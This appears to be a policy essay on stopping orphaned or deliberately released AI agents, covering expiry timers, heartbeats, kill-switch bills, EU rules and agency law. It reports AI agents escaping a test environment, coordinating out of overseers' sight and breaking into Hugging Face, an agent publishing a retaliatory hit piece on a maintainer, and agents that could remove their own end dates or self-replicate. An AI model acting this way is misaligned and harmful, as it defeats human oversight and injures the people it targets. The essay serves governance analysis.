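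heise online's *Permission for Hackback* reports that the interior minister compared this to an unattended suitcase, which the police deal with before asking who owns it. An opposition motion in the Deutscher Bundestag, *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr*, argued that the bill clearly exceeded what the constitution allows.

The suitcase comparison would suit an orphaned agent, whose owner may be impossible to find. But both countries' powers concern computer crime, and an orphaned agent that only answers email isn't committing any.

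### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers within months. Security companies and domain registries worked together to block the domains through which its makers could have controlled it, and the makers abandoned it. One version deleted itself in May 2009 but left an older version running on the same computers.

The rest had no end date. Conficker also accepted new instructions only if they carried its makers' digital signature, so the defenders who received its connections could count infected computers but not order them to stop. Nearly a million were still infected six years later, and a 2019 estimate, more than ten years after the worm appeared, put the number at about 500,000. Some of that decline must be due to people throwing old computers away.

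### Stop dates and control channels for agents

Malware enforces its own stop dates. These dates often worked because nobody involved wanted to remove them, which is also true of an abandoned agent's timer. The malware's author had chosen the date, and the computer's owner would have been glad to see the program stop. WannaCry shows how quickly this changes when someone wants the program to keep running, as some people who release agents will.

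An agent also differs from a worm in that it may be able to edit its own program. It could decide that its work is too important to stop and remove its end date, which Stuxnet could not do in June 2012. The end date should therefore be stored where the agent can read it but not change it. Reaching that date should stop all the agent's work, since Sobig and Stuxnet both stayed active after they stopped spreading.

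PlugX shows the danger of remote control. Suppose the hobbyist's agent checked in every day with a start-up that could also send it orders. If the start-up failed and its domain lapsed, a stranger could buy the domain for a few dollars, then keep approving the agent indefinitely or order it to send the wallet's contents elsewhere.

Requiring a digital signature on every message would prevent this, as long as the start-up's signing key wasn't sold along with the domain. The domain's new owner could then only stay silent, and an agent that fails closed would stop. An agent that fails open would carry on with nobody able to command it, like Conficker. The hobbyist could guard against that by giving a registry or a relative a second key that can only order the agent to stop.

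## What laws and bills require

A law could make an agent's authority lapse unless somebody renews it, require that somebody be able to stop the agent, or require only that somebody be named as responsible for it. Recent laws and bills mostly deal with stopping AI systems or naming the companies behind them. None of the main ones appears to end an agent's authority because its owner is gone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

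On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board to coordinate the attack, and that about 700 of them carried it out.

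OpenAI had been running an internal test that prompts models to look for advanced ways into computer systems. DW reports that the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to complete their task. They ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released.

The weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, so these agents had an owner that could stop them. OpenAI failed to contain them, and probably also failed to notice what they were doing. A law that only required an off switch would not have helped much, because OpenAI already had one.

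### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House in 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. A company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

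After such an incident, the department could order the company to use any of these powers, as long as the order was proportionate. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court.

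The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would have to verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. This requirement is sensible because in Liu and colleagues' tests of revocation, a login server recorded a revocation as delivered even though half the gateways had never received it.

A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which the company could afford for a long time.

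The bill covers only companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means. The company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, and developing the system must have taken computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

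The table applies these definitions to some examples, assuming in each case that the model passes the $100 million test.

| Example | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company earning $5 billion a year from access to its own closed model | Yes | It runs the model for customers and earns enough |
| A company that publishes a model's weights and does nothing else | Apparently not | It doesn't run the model for anyone |
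| A cloud company earning $600 million a year from running somebody else's open-weight model | Yes | The company need not have developed the model |
| A small host earning $20 million a year from the same model | No | It earns too little |
| The hobbyist, running the model at home | No | The hobbyist offers it to nobody and earns too little |

The bill would not require the small cloud company to be able to stop an agent, so an agent that could no longer run on the large company's servers could move there.

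The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, considering, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. It could therefore try to bring publishers of open weights within the rules. It might also have to adjust the cost threshold. If "prevailing" cloud prices halved, a model's computing cost would fall from $150 million to $75 million, and the same model could drop out of the definition.

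### Incidents the bill would miss

The bill's definition of a serious incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Yet in the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to the problems the break-in caused.

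The department could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the department would still face the problem that OpenAI had not yet released the model. Congress could fix both problems by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

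The bill would also not cover most orphaned agents. Its definition of a serious incident includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes this as a risky action the developer didn't intend, though the definition sets no minimum level of harm. An orphaned agent is usually still pursuing the goal its owner chose, so this part of the definition would not apply, even long after the owner's death. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts as a serious incident, but the hobbyist's agent is unlikely to cause that much harm.

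The power to suspend individual accounts would be more useful here. A company would have to be able to suspend any account that it or the department considered likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Suppose an AI model company's terms required customers to confirm once a year that they were still responsible for their agents. A dead customer's account would be in breach within a year, and the company would have to be able to suspend it. The bill wouldn't require any company to adopt such a term, or to suspend every account that broke it.

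### Objections and progress in Congress

O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993, with government agencies holding spare keys to it. The comparison seems only partly fair, because under the AI bill the government would send an order to a company rather than hold a key of its own. Companies that host models can already close their customers' accounts.

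Shutting down a popular model would stop every agent that relied on it, including those at hospitals and power companies. The bill directs the department to account for this risk when it writes the rules, and to consider requiring that companies can move essential work to a backup system or an earlier model.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

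Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies to build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress would kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, calls this the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation.

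The government already has some power over AI models. According to Lieu's office, the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, though the office calls the law an awkward fit.

States might also act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown and expiry aren't on that list, so a state could apparently still require either.

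### A register of providers

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on the day OpenAI said the Hugging Face agents were its own. The bill mainly concerns agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that large online platforms would have to let a user's agent do what the user could do, through a separate interface for agents. The companies that supply these agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law. The FTC could remove a company that broke the rules.

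The register would name the provider, who is often not the agent's owner. If a customer died, the provider's registration would still be valid, so the customer's agent could keep buying things. Removing a provider from the register could cut off all its customers' agents at once, including those with attentive owners.

The bill would also instruct the standards agency NIST to choose or write standards for delegating authority to an agent, revoking that authority, and verifying the agent's identity and registration. The FTC would set standard terms for the delegation. An expiry period of, say, 90 days would fit well in those terms.

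Without a rule like that, the bill could make orphaned agents slightly harder to stop. A platform could revoke an agent's access in appropriate cases, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them, so a cautious platform might keep serving an agent whose owner had disappeared. The standard terms could deal with this by treating an owner's failure to renew as a valid reason for refusal.

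The bill assumes that people get their agents from a provider, and it doesn't cover agents that operate a browser as if they were the user. A hobbyist's home-built agent could both lack a provider and operate a browser this way. The bill also leaves open whether the user, the seller, the platform or the provider should bear consumers' losses from an agent's mistake. It was before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

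### The stop button in EU law

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and it comes closest to requiring an off switch for agents. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

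Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products. It also covers systems used in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that sells used lenses would almost certainly fall outside it. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

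Under the Act, the company that makes a system must either build in ways to oversee it or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. The deployer must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find no clear duty on the deployer to put the maker's measures into practice, so a maker could specify a stop procedure that the deployer never sets up.

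They also argue that stop buttons work poorly for agents. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if its designer can specify those events in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Returning to an earlier safe state may be impossible after an agent has done something irreversible. Agents can also be too fast and too numerous for a person to follow.

The point about safe states is strong, because the half-finished database migration described earlier had no safe state to return to unless somebody had planned one. The objection about predicting events is weaker against expiry and heartbeats, because their designers don't have to foresee what the agent might do wrong. Article 14 doesn't require expiry or heartbeats, so a high-risk agent could have a working stop button and keep running after everybody who knew about the button had left.

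Twenty-four companies have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code treats loss of control as a serious risk but doesn't cover emergency stops. It mentions ways to identify agents as a possible safeguard, but each company may decide it doesn't need them.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that companies limit what their agents can access and make people accountable for them. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require services to put the provider's name or code in a file's metadata. The metadata can help trace a picture to the company whose service made it, but it doesn't identify an agent's owner.

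### When a human agent's principal dies

Under American common law, a human agent's authority ends when the principal dies, though in the modern version of the rule it ends only once the agent has notice of the death. An estate agent who hears that a client has died, for example, can't then sell the client's house under the old instructions.

This rule doesn't transfer easily to software. The standard legal definition of agency requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and it is doubtful that a program can legally consent. Even if a court decided that a dead owner's agent had lost its authority, the agent's tokens would still work. The notice rule would also be hard to apply. A court would have to decide whether an unread message about the death, in a mailbox the agent could search, counted as notice.

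Agency law could also give owners the wrong incentive. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a warning that the less people control an agent, the less likely they are to be liable for its wrongs. If courts applied that principle directly to AI, an owner might reduce their liability by removing the tether. Several parties, including the model's developer, the company that offers the agent and the user, usually contribute to an agent's behaviour, and each could blame the others or the agent's autonomy.

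Kolt wants agents to be more visible to regulators and the public, and discusses proposals for agent identifiers, continuous monitoring and activity logs. One proposal he cites would give agents identifiers comparable to business registrations. Legislators could also borrow the rule that registered companies must keep filing. In Britain, for example, the registrar can strike off a company that stops submitting its annual statement. If an agent's entry lapsed in the same way, that would at least show that its owner had stopped responding, as in the expiring register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

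A law could correct the incentive by making the last registered owner liable for an agent until its authority ended or another person formally accepted the agent. The owner would then benefit from a tether. If services enforced a 90-day expiry, an owner who stopped renewing would be liable for at most another 90 days of the agent's actions, while an owner who removed the expiry date would remain liable indefinitely.

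### Who could be penalised

Liability works best against people who are alive, solvent and identifiable. If an owner has died, a victim may be able to claim against the estate, but usually only for a limited time. If the owner was a company that has since been wound up, there may be nobody left to sue. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by applying its large daily fines to companies that are easy to find, but it fines them for failing to keep or use a shutdown capability, not because a customer has disappeared.

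When nobody can find an agent's owner, a regulator has to turn to someone who can still act, such as the mail provider, the cloud company or the bank. A fair rule would fine a mail provider only if it ignored a notice, not simply because one of its millions of customers had died. Once a registry or regulator told the provider that the owner had stopped responding, the provider would have, say, seven days to suspend the agent's access. The agent could not appeal, but an owner who had only been on holiday should have a quick way to restore that access.

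Executors and liquidators already have to find the accounts and contracts of a dead person or failed company. A law could also require them to find AI agents and give them authority to stop any they find. A register would help them learn which agents exist.

### What a publisher of open weights could do

A company can't stop a copy of its model on somebody else's computer, so a duty to do so would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Suppose a company publishes its weights and earns $600 million a year from hosting the same model. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the company, which could shut down its own servers. But if the department interpreted "shut down" to include every downloaded copy, the company would be in breach from the day the rule applied and could be fined up to $730 million a year. Congress should state in the bill whether it intends that result.

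The bill's sponsors have mainly been concerned with closed-weight models. Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because advanced models of this kind are already breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability makes sense for these models, since the developers control the machines they run on.

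A publisher of open weights could meet duties that apply before or at the time of release. It could measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's safeguards, and publish the result. It could offer the model only as a hosted service for the first three months, so that it could still withdraw the model during that time. If it also supplied software for running agents, it could have that software set an expiry date by default. A regulator could check all of this while the publisher still exists and can be held responsible.

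## Abandoned agents and deliberately detached agents

A timer in an agent's own software generally works against neglect but not against deliberate detachment. A publisher can ship the software with an expiry date switched on, but whoever installs it can switch the date off. Checks that outside companies run can stop some agents that people release on purpose. Tethers can still miss neglect, because an owner can stop paying attention without changing anything that a tether measures.

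| Case | What would stop the agent | What would not | What the case depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee leaves and forgets an agent | Expiry that only a named person can extend | A heartbeat from the company's servers, which keep running | Whether the agent's new owner knows about it |
| A firm goes bankrupt | Unpaid bills, or a heartbeat from servers that shut down | Revocation by staff who have lost their jobs | Whether a buyer takes over the accounts |
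| An owner dies | Expiry or a heartbeat that needs a person | Revocation, unless the heirs know about the agent | Whether anyone or anything else can renew |
| A careless hobbyist runs an open-weight model at home | A timer that is on by default | Refusal by a model company or cloud company | Whether the hobbyist left the timer on |
| Someone releases an agent on purpose | Refusal by services the agent can't replace | Any timer or lock the releaser can remove | How many suppliers will serve the agent |
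| An agent escapes | Cutting its power or credentials while its weights are still on the owner's machines | A timer the agent can edit | How soon the owner notices, and whether the agent has copied itself |

### Owners who forget, fail or die

Companies have prepared most for employees who forget about their agents, but default settings can hide these abandoned agents. In Microsoft's Entra directory, an agent passes to its sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, the agent keeps all its permissions, and nobody receives an alert unless the company has set up extra workflows, which can include emails to co-sponsors. The 30-day limit on transfers suggested earlier would make the manager decide whether to keep the agent.

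Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) explains that administrators can find Copilot agents whose makers have left and then block or delete them. Because this is revocation, it depends on an administrator looking for those agents.

When a firm goes bankrupt, many of its agents stop because nobody pays the bills. But a liquidator, who sells the firm's assets to pay its debts, may keep a profitable agent running or sell it. Ownership may be unclear if nobody remembers who built the agent. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an employee who creates an AI on a start-up's server and then leaves. That AI later creates a second one that nobody can trace. Fagan would give the second AI to the start-up, because only insiders could reach the server. By that reasoning, a liquidator would take over such an agent along with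 the servers.

Some organisations never have a liquidator. Hu and Fangting mention groups that govern themselves by voting on a blockchain and gradually become inactive as members lose interest. Nobody formally declares such a group defunct, so there is no event to end its agents' authority.

If an individual owner dies without having set up expiry or a personal heartbeat, the heirs can ask a mail provider or cloud company to close the agent's accounts. On a blockchain, there may be nobody to ask. Hu and Fangting point out that in 2016, stopping one program, The DAO, required a disputed change to the whole network it ran on.

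A careless hobbyist may still be around while their agent does harm. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent then searched through his past work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy. It was still active on GitHub, a code-sharing site, when nobody had yet claimed responsibility.

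Shambaugh reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. A thirty-day timer would have made no difference. A registered owner might have helped, because Shambaugh could have contacted that person on the first day. If the operator had run an open-weight model at home, no model company could have cut the agent off.

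### Releasers and escapes

Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter, has met people, some with plenty of money, who say they intend to release swarms of agents with no owner. These people see it as performance art, or are convinced that software can never be dangerous.

Someone who deliberately detaches an agent can remove a timer or a lock from an open-weight model. But if the agent's bank, mail provider and cloud company all refuse agents without a current owner, that person has to invent an owner or find other suppliers. These outside checks would probably deter less determined people.

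When an agent escapes, its owner usually wants to stop it but may not know what it is doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, about two months before an audit revealed what it meant. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

Credentials that expired at the end of each test run might have limited these agents without anyone having to notice them, unless the agents had stolen other credentials. Once an agent has copied itself to machines its owner doesn't control, the owner has little more power over it than anyone else does.

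### How common orphaned agents are

There appears to be no reliable count of orphaned agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. They warn that the figures are rough and that a vendor of control tools was behind the survey.

The figures come from an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, ran in January, with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The company sells software for finding and managing machine identities, including those of agents, so it benefits if businesses worry about agents they can't see.

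The original finding was that 82% of organisations had discovered "previously unknown" agents in the past year. An agent can be unknown without being unapproved or orphaned. For example, a sales department may have approved an agent that the security team had never heard of, and the agent's owner may still work there. The alliance's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the agents in the survey had already been discovered. The survey also counts organisations rather than agents, so a company that found one unknown agent counts as much as one that found a thousand.

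Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) adds that just 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. According to South, a full process would delete the agent's identity and also transfer or shut down whatever the agent owns. Some companies could not start this process because they don't know which agents they have. In a survey on machine credentials published by the Cloud Security Alliance, more than 16% of organisations did not track the creation of new AI-related identities.

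*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security, another company that sells security for agents, analysed thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Anyone outside the customer's company could potentially start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending an unsigned request. Across all the agents, 19% used keys that never expired.

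A dormant agent isn't necessarily an orphan. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts is idle for about 90 days at a time and could be among the 32% that had been idle for between 60 and 180 days. An orphan that answers email every day wouldn't appear in the dormant figures. The share of orphans could therefore be well above or below 44%, even among Arrakis's customers, who may not be typical.

There is even less evidence about escaped agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by searching for odd names and repeated phrases. In most cases they couldn't tell who was running the agents, and much of the activity is unconfirmed.

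AI companies can search their own records. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found four incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, or about one per 35,000 transcripts. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish such information every quarter, including how often agents try to escape.

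### A thousand ownerless agents

A tether can change the mix of ownerless agents that keep running. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 ownerless agents, 900 neglected and 100 released on purpose. If a tether stops 80% of the neglected agents and none of the others, 180 neglected agents and 100 deliberately released ones keep running. The deliberately released share rises from 10% to 36%.

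If the tether stops a fraction *s* of the neglected agents, the deliberate share of those left is

100 / (100 + 900(1 − *s*)).

At *s* = 0.95, only 145 agents are left, and 69% of them were released deliberately. A finding that most ownerless agents were released deliberately could therefore mean that tethers were working well against neglect.

The number of agents is a less useful measure of harm if some agents do much more harm than others. If each deliberately detached agent does ten times as much harm as a neglected one, the 80% tether reduces their combined number by 72% but total harm by only 38%.

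The calculation so far assumes that every owner leaves the tether on. If only a fraction *a* do so, 900(1 − *as*) neglected agents remain. The table compares a mild tether, which sends a few reminders, with a strict one, which requires frequent renewals.

| Tether | Stops, when on | Owners who have it on | Neglected agents left | All agents left | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
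| Mild, on by default | 80% | 95% | 216 | 316 | 32% |
| Strict, on by default | 95% | 60% | 387 | 487 | 21% |
| Strict, off by default | 95% | 20% | 729 | 829 | 12% |

The strict tether works better when it is on, but it leaves more agents running because 40% of owners have switched it off. It would match the mild tether only if 80% of owners kept it on. The real result could be worse, since the owners most annoyed by reminders may also be the most likely to forget their agents.

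These owners blur the line between neglect and intent. They removed the tether on purpose, but they never meant to set the agent free.

For neglected agents, the default probably matters more than the strength of the tether, because someone who forgets an agent may never have opened its settings. By default, Microsoft silently transfers the agent to a manager, which keeps it running. Suspending the agent until the manager accepts it would instead stop it, with no extra work for the person leaving. Defaults have no effect on the 100 deliberately detached agents, because their releasers will change any setting that gets in the way. Only checks that the releasers don't control can reduce that number.

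### Agents that support themselves

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper by Dawn Song and her co-authors, argues that AI agents could soon sustain themselves without people. It describes four levels of independence.

- Level 1: a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money. Ending the program or revoking its credentials stops it.
- Level 2: the agent earns enough to pay its own bills but depends on a particular host, which can shut it down.
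- Level 3: the agent can start copies on other hosts, so shutting down one copy isn't enough.
- Level 4: the agent also changes its own tools and tactics when services try to block it.

Most abandoned agents are probably at level 1 and stop running when their owner's payments stop. A level 2 agent can keep running after its owner is gone and the owner's bank card no longer works.

Developers may have a financial reason to build such agents, because the developer of an agent that depends on one platform can lose the income whenever the platform suspends the account. Song and her co-authors describe several ways to divide the earnings. Each copy of the agent could keep its own money, share a wallet with the other copies and the developer, or pay the developer part of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Those arrangements would help anyone trying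 to stop the agents, because the payments might be traceable to the developer, who could empty a shared wallet.

Song and her co-authors acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that researchers lack good tests that measure an agent's income and costs together. But they argue that even a few self-supporting agents could matter, as a few botnets did.

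Ball goes further and calls self-sovereign agents inevitable, whatever governments do. He opposes a full ban because it would shut these agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as he thinks the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. Instead, he would give every agent a permanent identifier that leads to its owner, if it has one. An ownerless agent could trade lawfully until it committed a crime, and then services would blacklist it and freeze its assets. He would also make it hard for ownerless agents to buy houses or operate machinery.

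This gives an agent a reason to obey the law if lawful work pays enough. Ball himself expects competition to push pay for online gig work down to subsistence, and thinks crime will sometimes pay much better, so legal status alone might not keep many agents law-abiding. Even if some self-sovereign agents are inevitable, a rule that kept their number at 100 instead of 10,000 would be worth having.

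Ball's scheme also does little about abandonment. If the hobbyist died and the lens-selling agent could cover its own costs, it could keep running indefinitely without breaking any law.

Hadfield and colleagues put more weight on the traceable owners and payment limits described earlier. An agent that can't deal with banks or ordinary businesses will find it harder to grow. These measures should work best at levels 1 and 2, where an agent still depends on particular suppliers, and worst against an agent that already earns and spends cryptocurrency.

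They are more cautious about making agents legal persons that others can sue. In August 2026 Argentina's Congress was considering a type of company that people would own but only agents would operate, and Delaware had introduced a similar proposal the month before. Such a company could give victims something to sue after the people behind it disappeared. But people could also use it to avoid liability for their agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses requiring an agent with legal status to carry insurance or post a bond, while keeping the people who deploy it or profit from it liable.

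### Finders keepers

Fagan wants every agent to have an owner who can pay tax and answer for harm. Fagan worries that people will disown profitable agents and secretly keep the income. If an agent is on a cloud service and nobody can trace its owner, Fagan would give it to the first person who takes control of it, much as the law often gives a wild animal to whoever captures it. Decrypted access to the agent's code would count as capture, because such access is easy to verify.

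When an agent is worth less than it costs to capture, a government or charity could offer a bounty for capturing it. Fagan sees no advantage in making the state the automatic owner, because the state would still have to capture the agent before it could control it, and other people would have less reason to try to capture it themselves.

The proposal would give people with the right skills a reason to look for ownerless agents, and it could work even for agents that never had a tether. But Fagan notes that it would require changes to hacking law and cloud contracts. Thieves could then break into a stranger's account and claim that the agent had looked ownerless. Requiring public notice and a waiting period before any transfer of ownership would protect an owner who was only temporarily absent, such as in hospital.

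Unlike a wild animal, an agent can also have copies, and capturing one leaves the rest running. An owner could disown an agent and have a friend capture it to escape responsibility for what it had already done. Preventing this would require the original owner to remain liable for earlier harm.

### Detecting and punishing the removal of a tether

Animal law also punishes people who abandon their animals, and Hu and Fangting suggest a similar approach to agents. A law could make it an offence to remove an agent's tether, but it could be enforced only if somebody noticed the removal.

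Deleting an agent's expiry timer on a home computer leaves no sign elsewhere. A mail provider that required an approval could notice if it was missing, but couldn't tell whether the owner had removed the tether, had died or had never set one up. The provider can refuse the agent in all three cases, but a court would need to know which one applied before punishing anyone. Modified software is easier to find if someone shares it publicly, though other people may already have copied it, as happened with altered versions of WannaCry.

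A ban on removing tethers would also catch people with good reasons, such as a developer testing the software or an owner replacing one timer with another. A fairer rule would penalise someone for leaving an agent to act on other people's services without a working tether. Another option, suggested in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, is to hold the people behind an agent liable for harm, especially if they left out legally required safeguards. An owner who had removed the tether might then have to pay for damage when a more careful owner would not.

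Penalties deter only people who expect to be identified. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous even when coming forward, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that people who act from ideology or malice may not fear the law. A company is easier to deter because it has assets to lose and employees who might report it.
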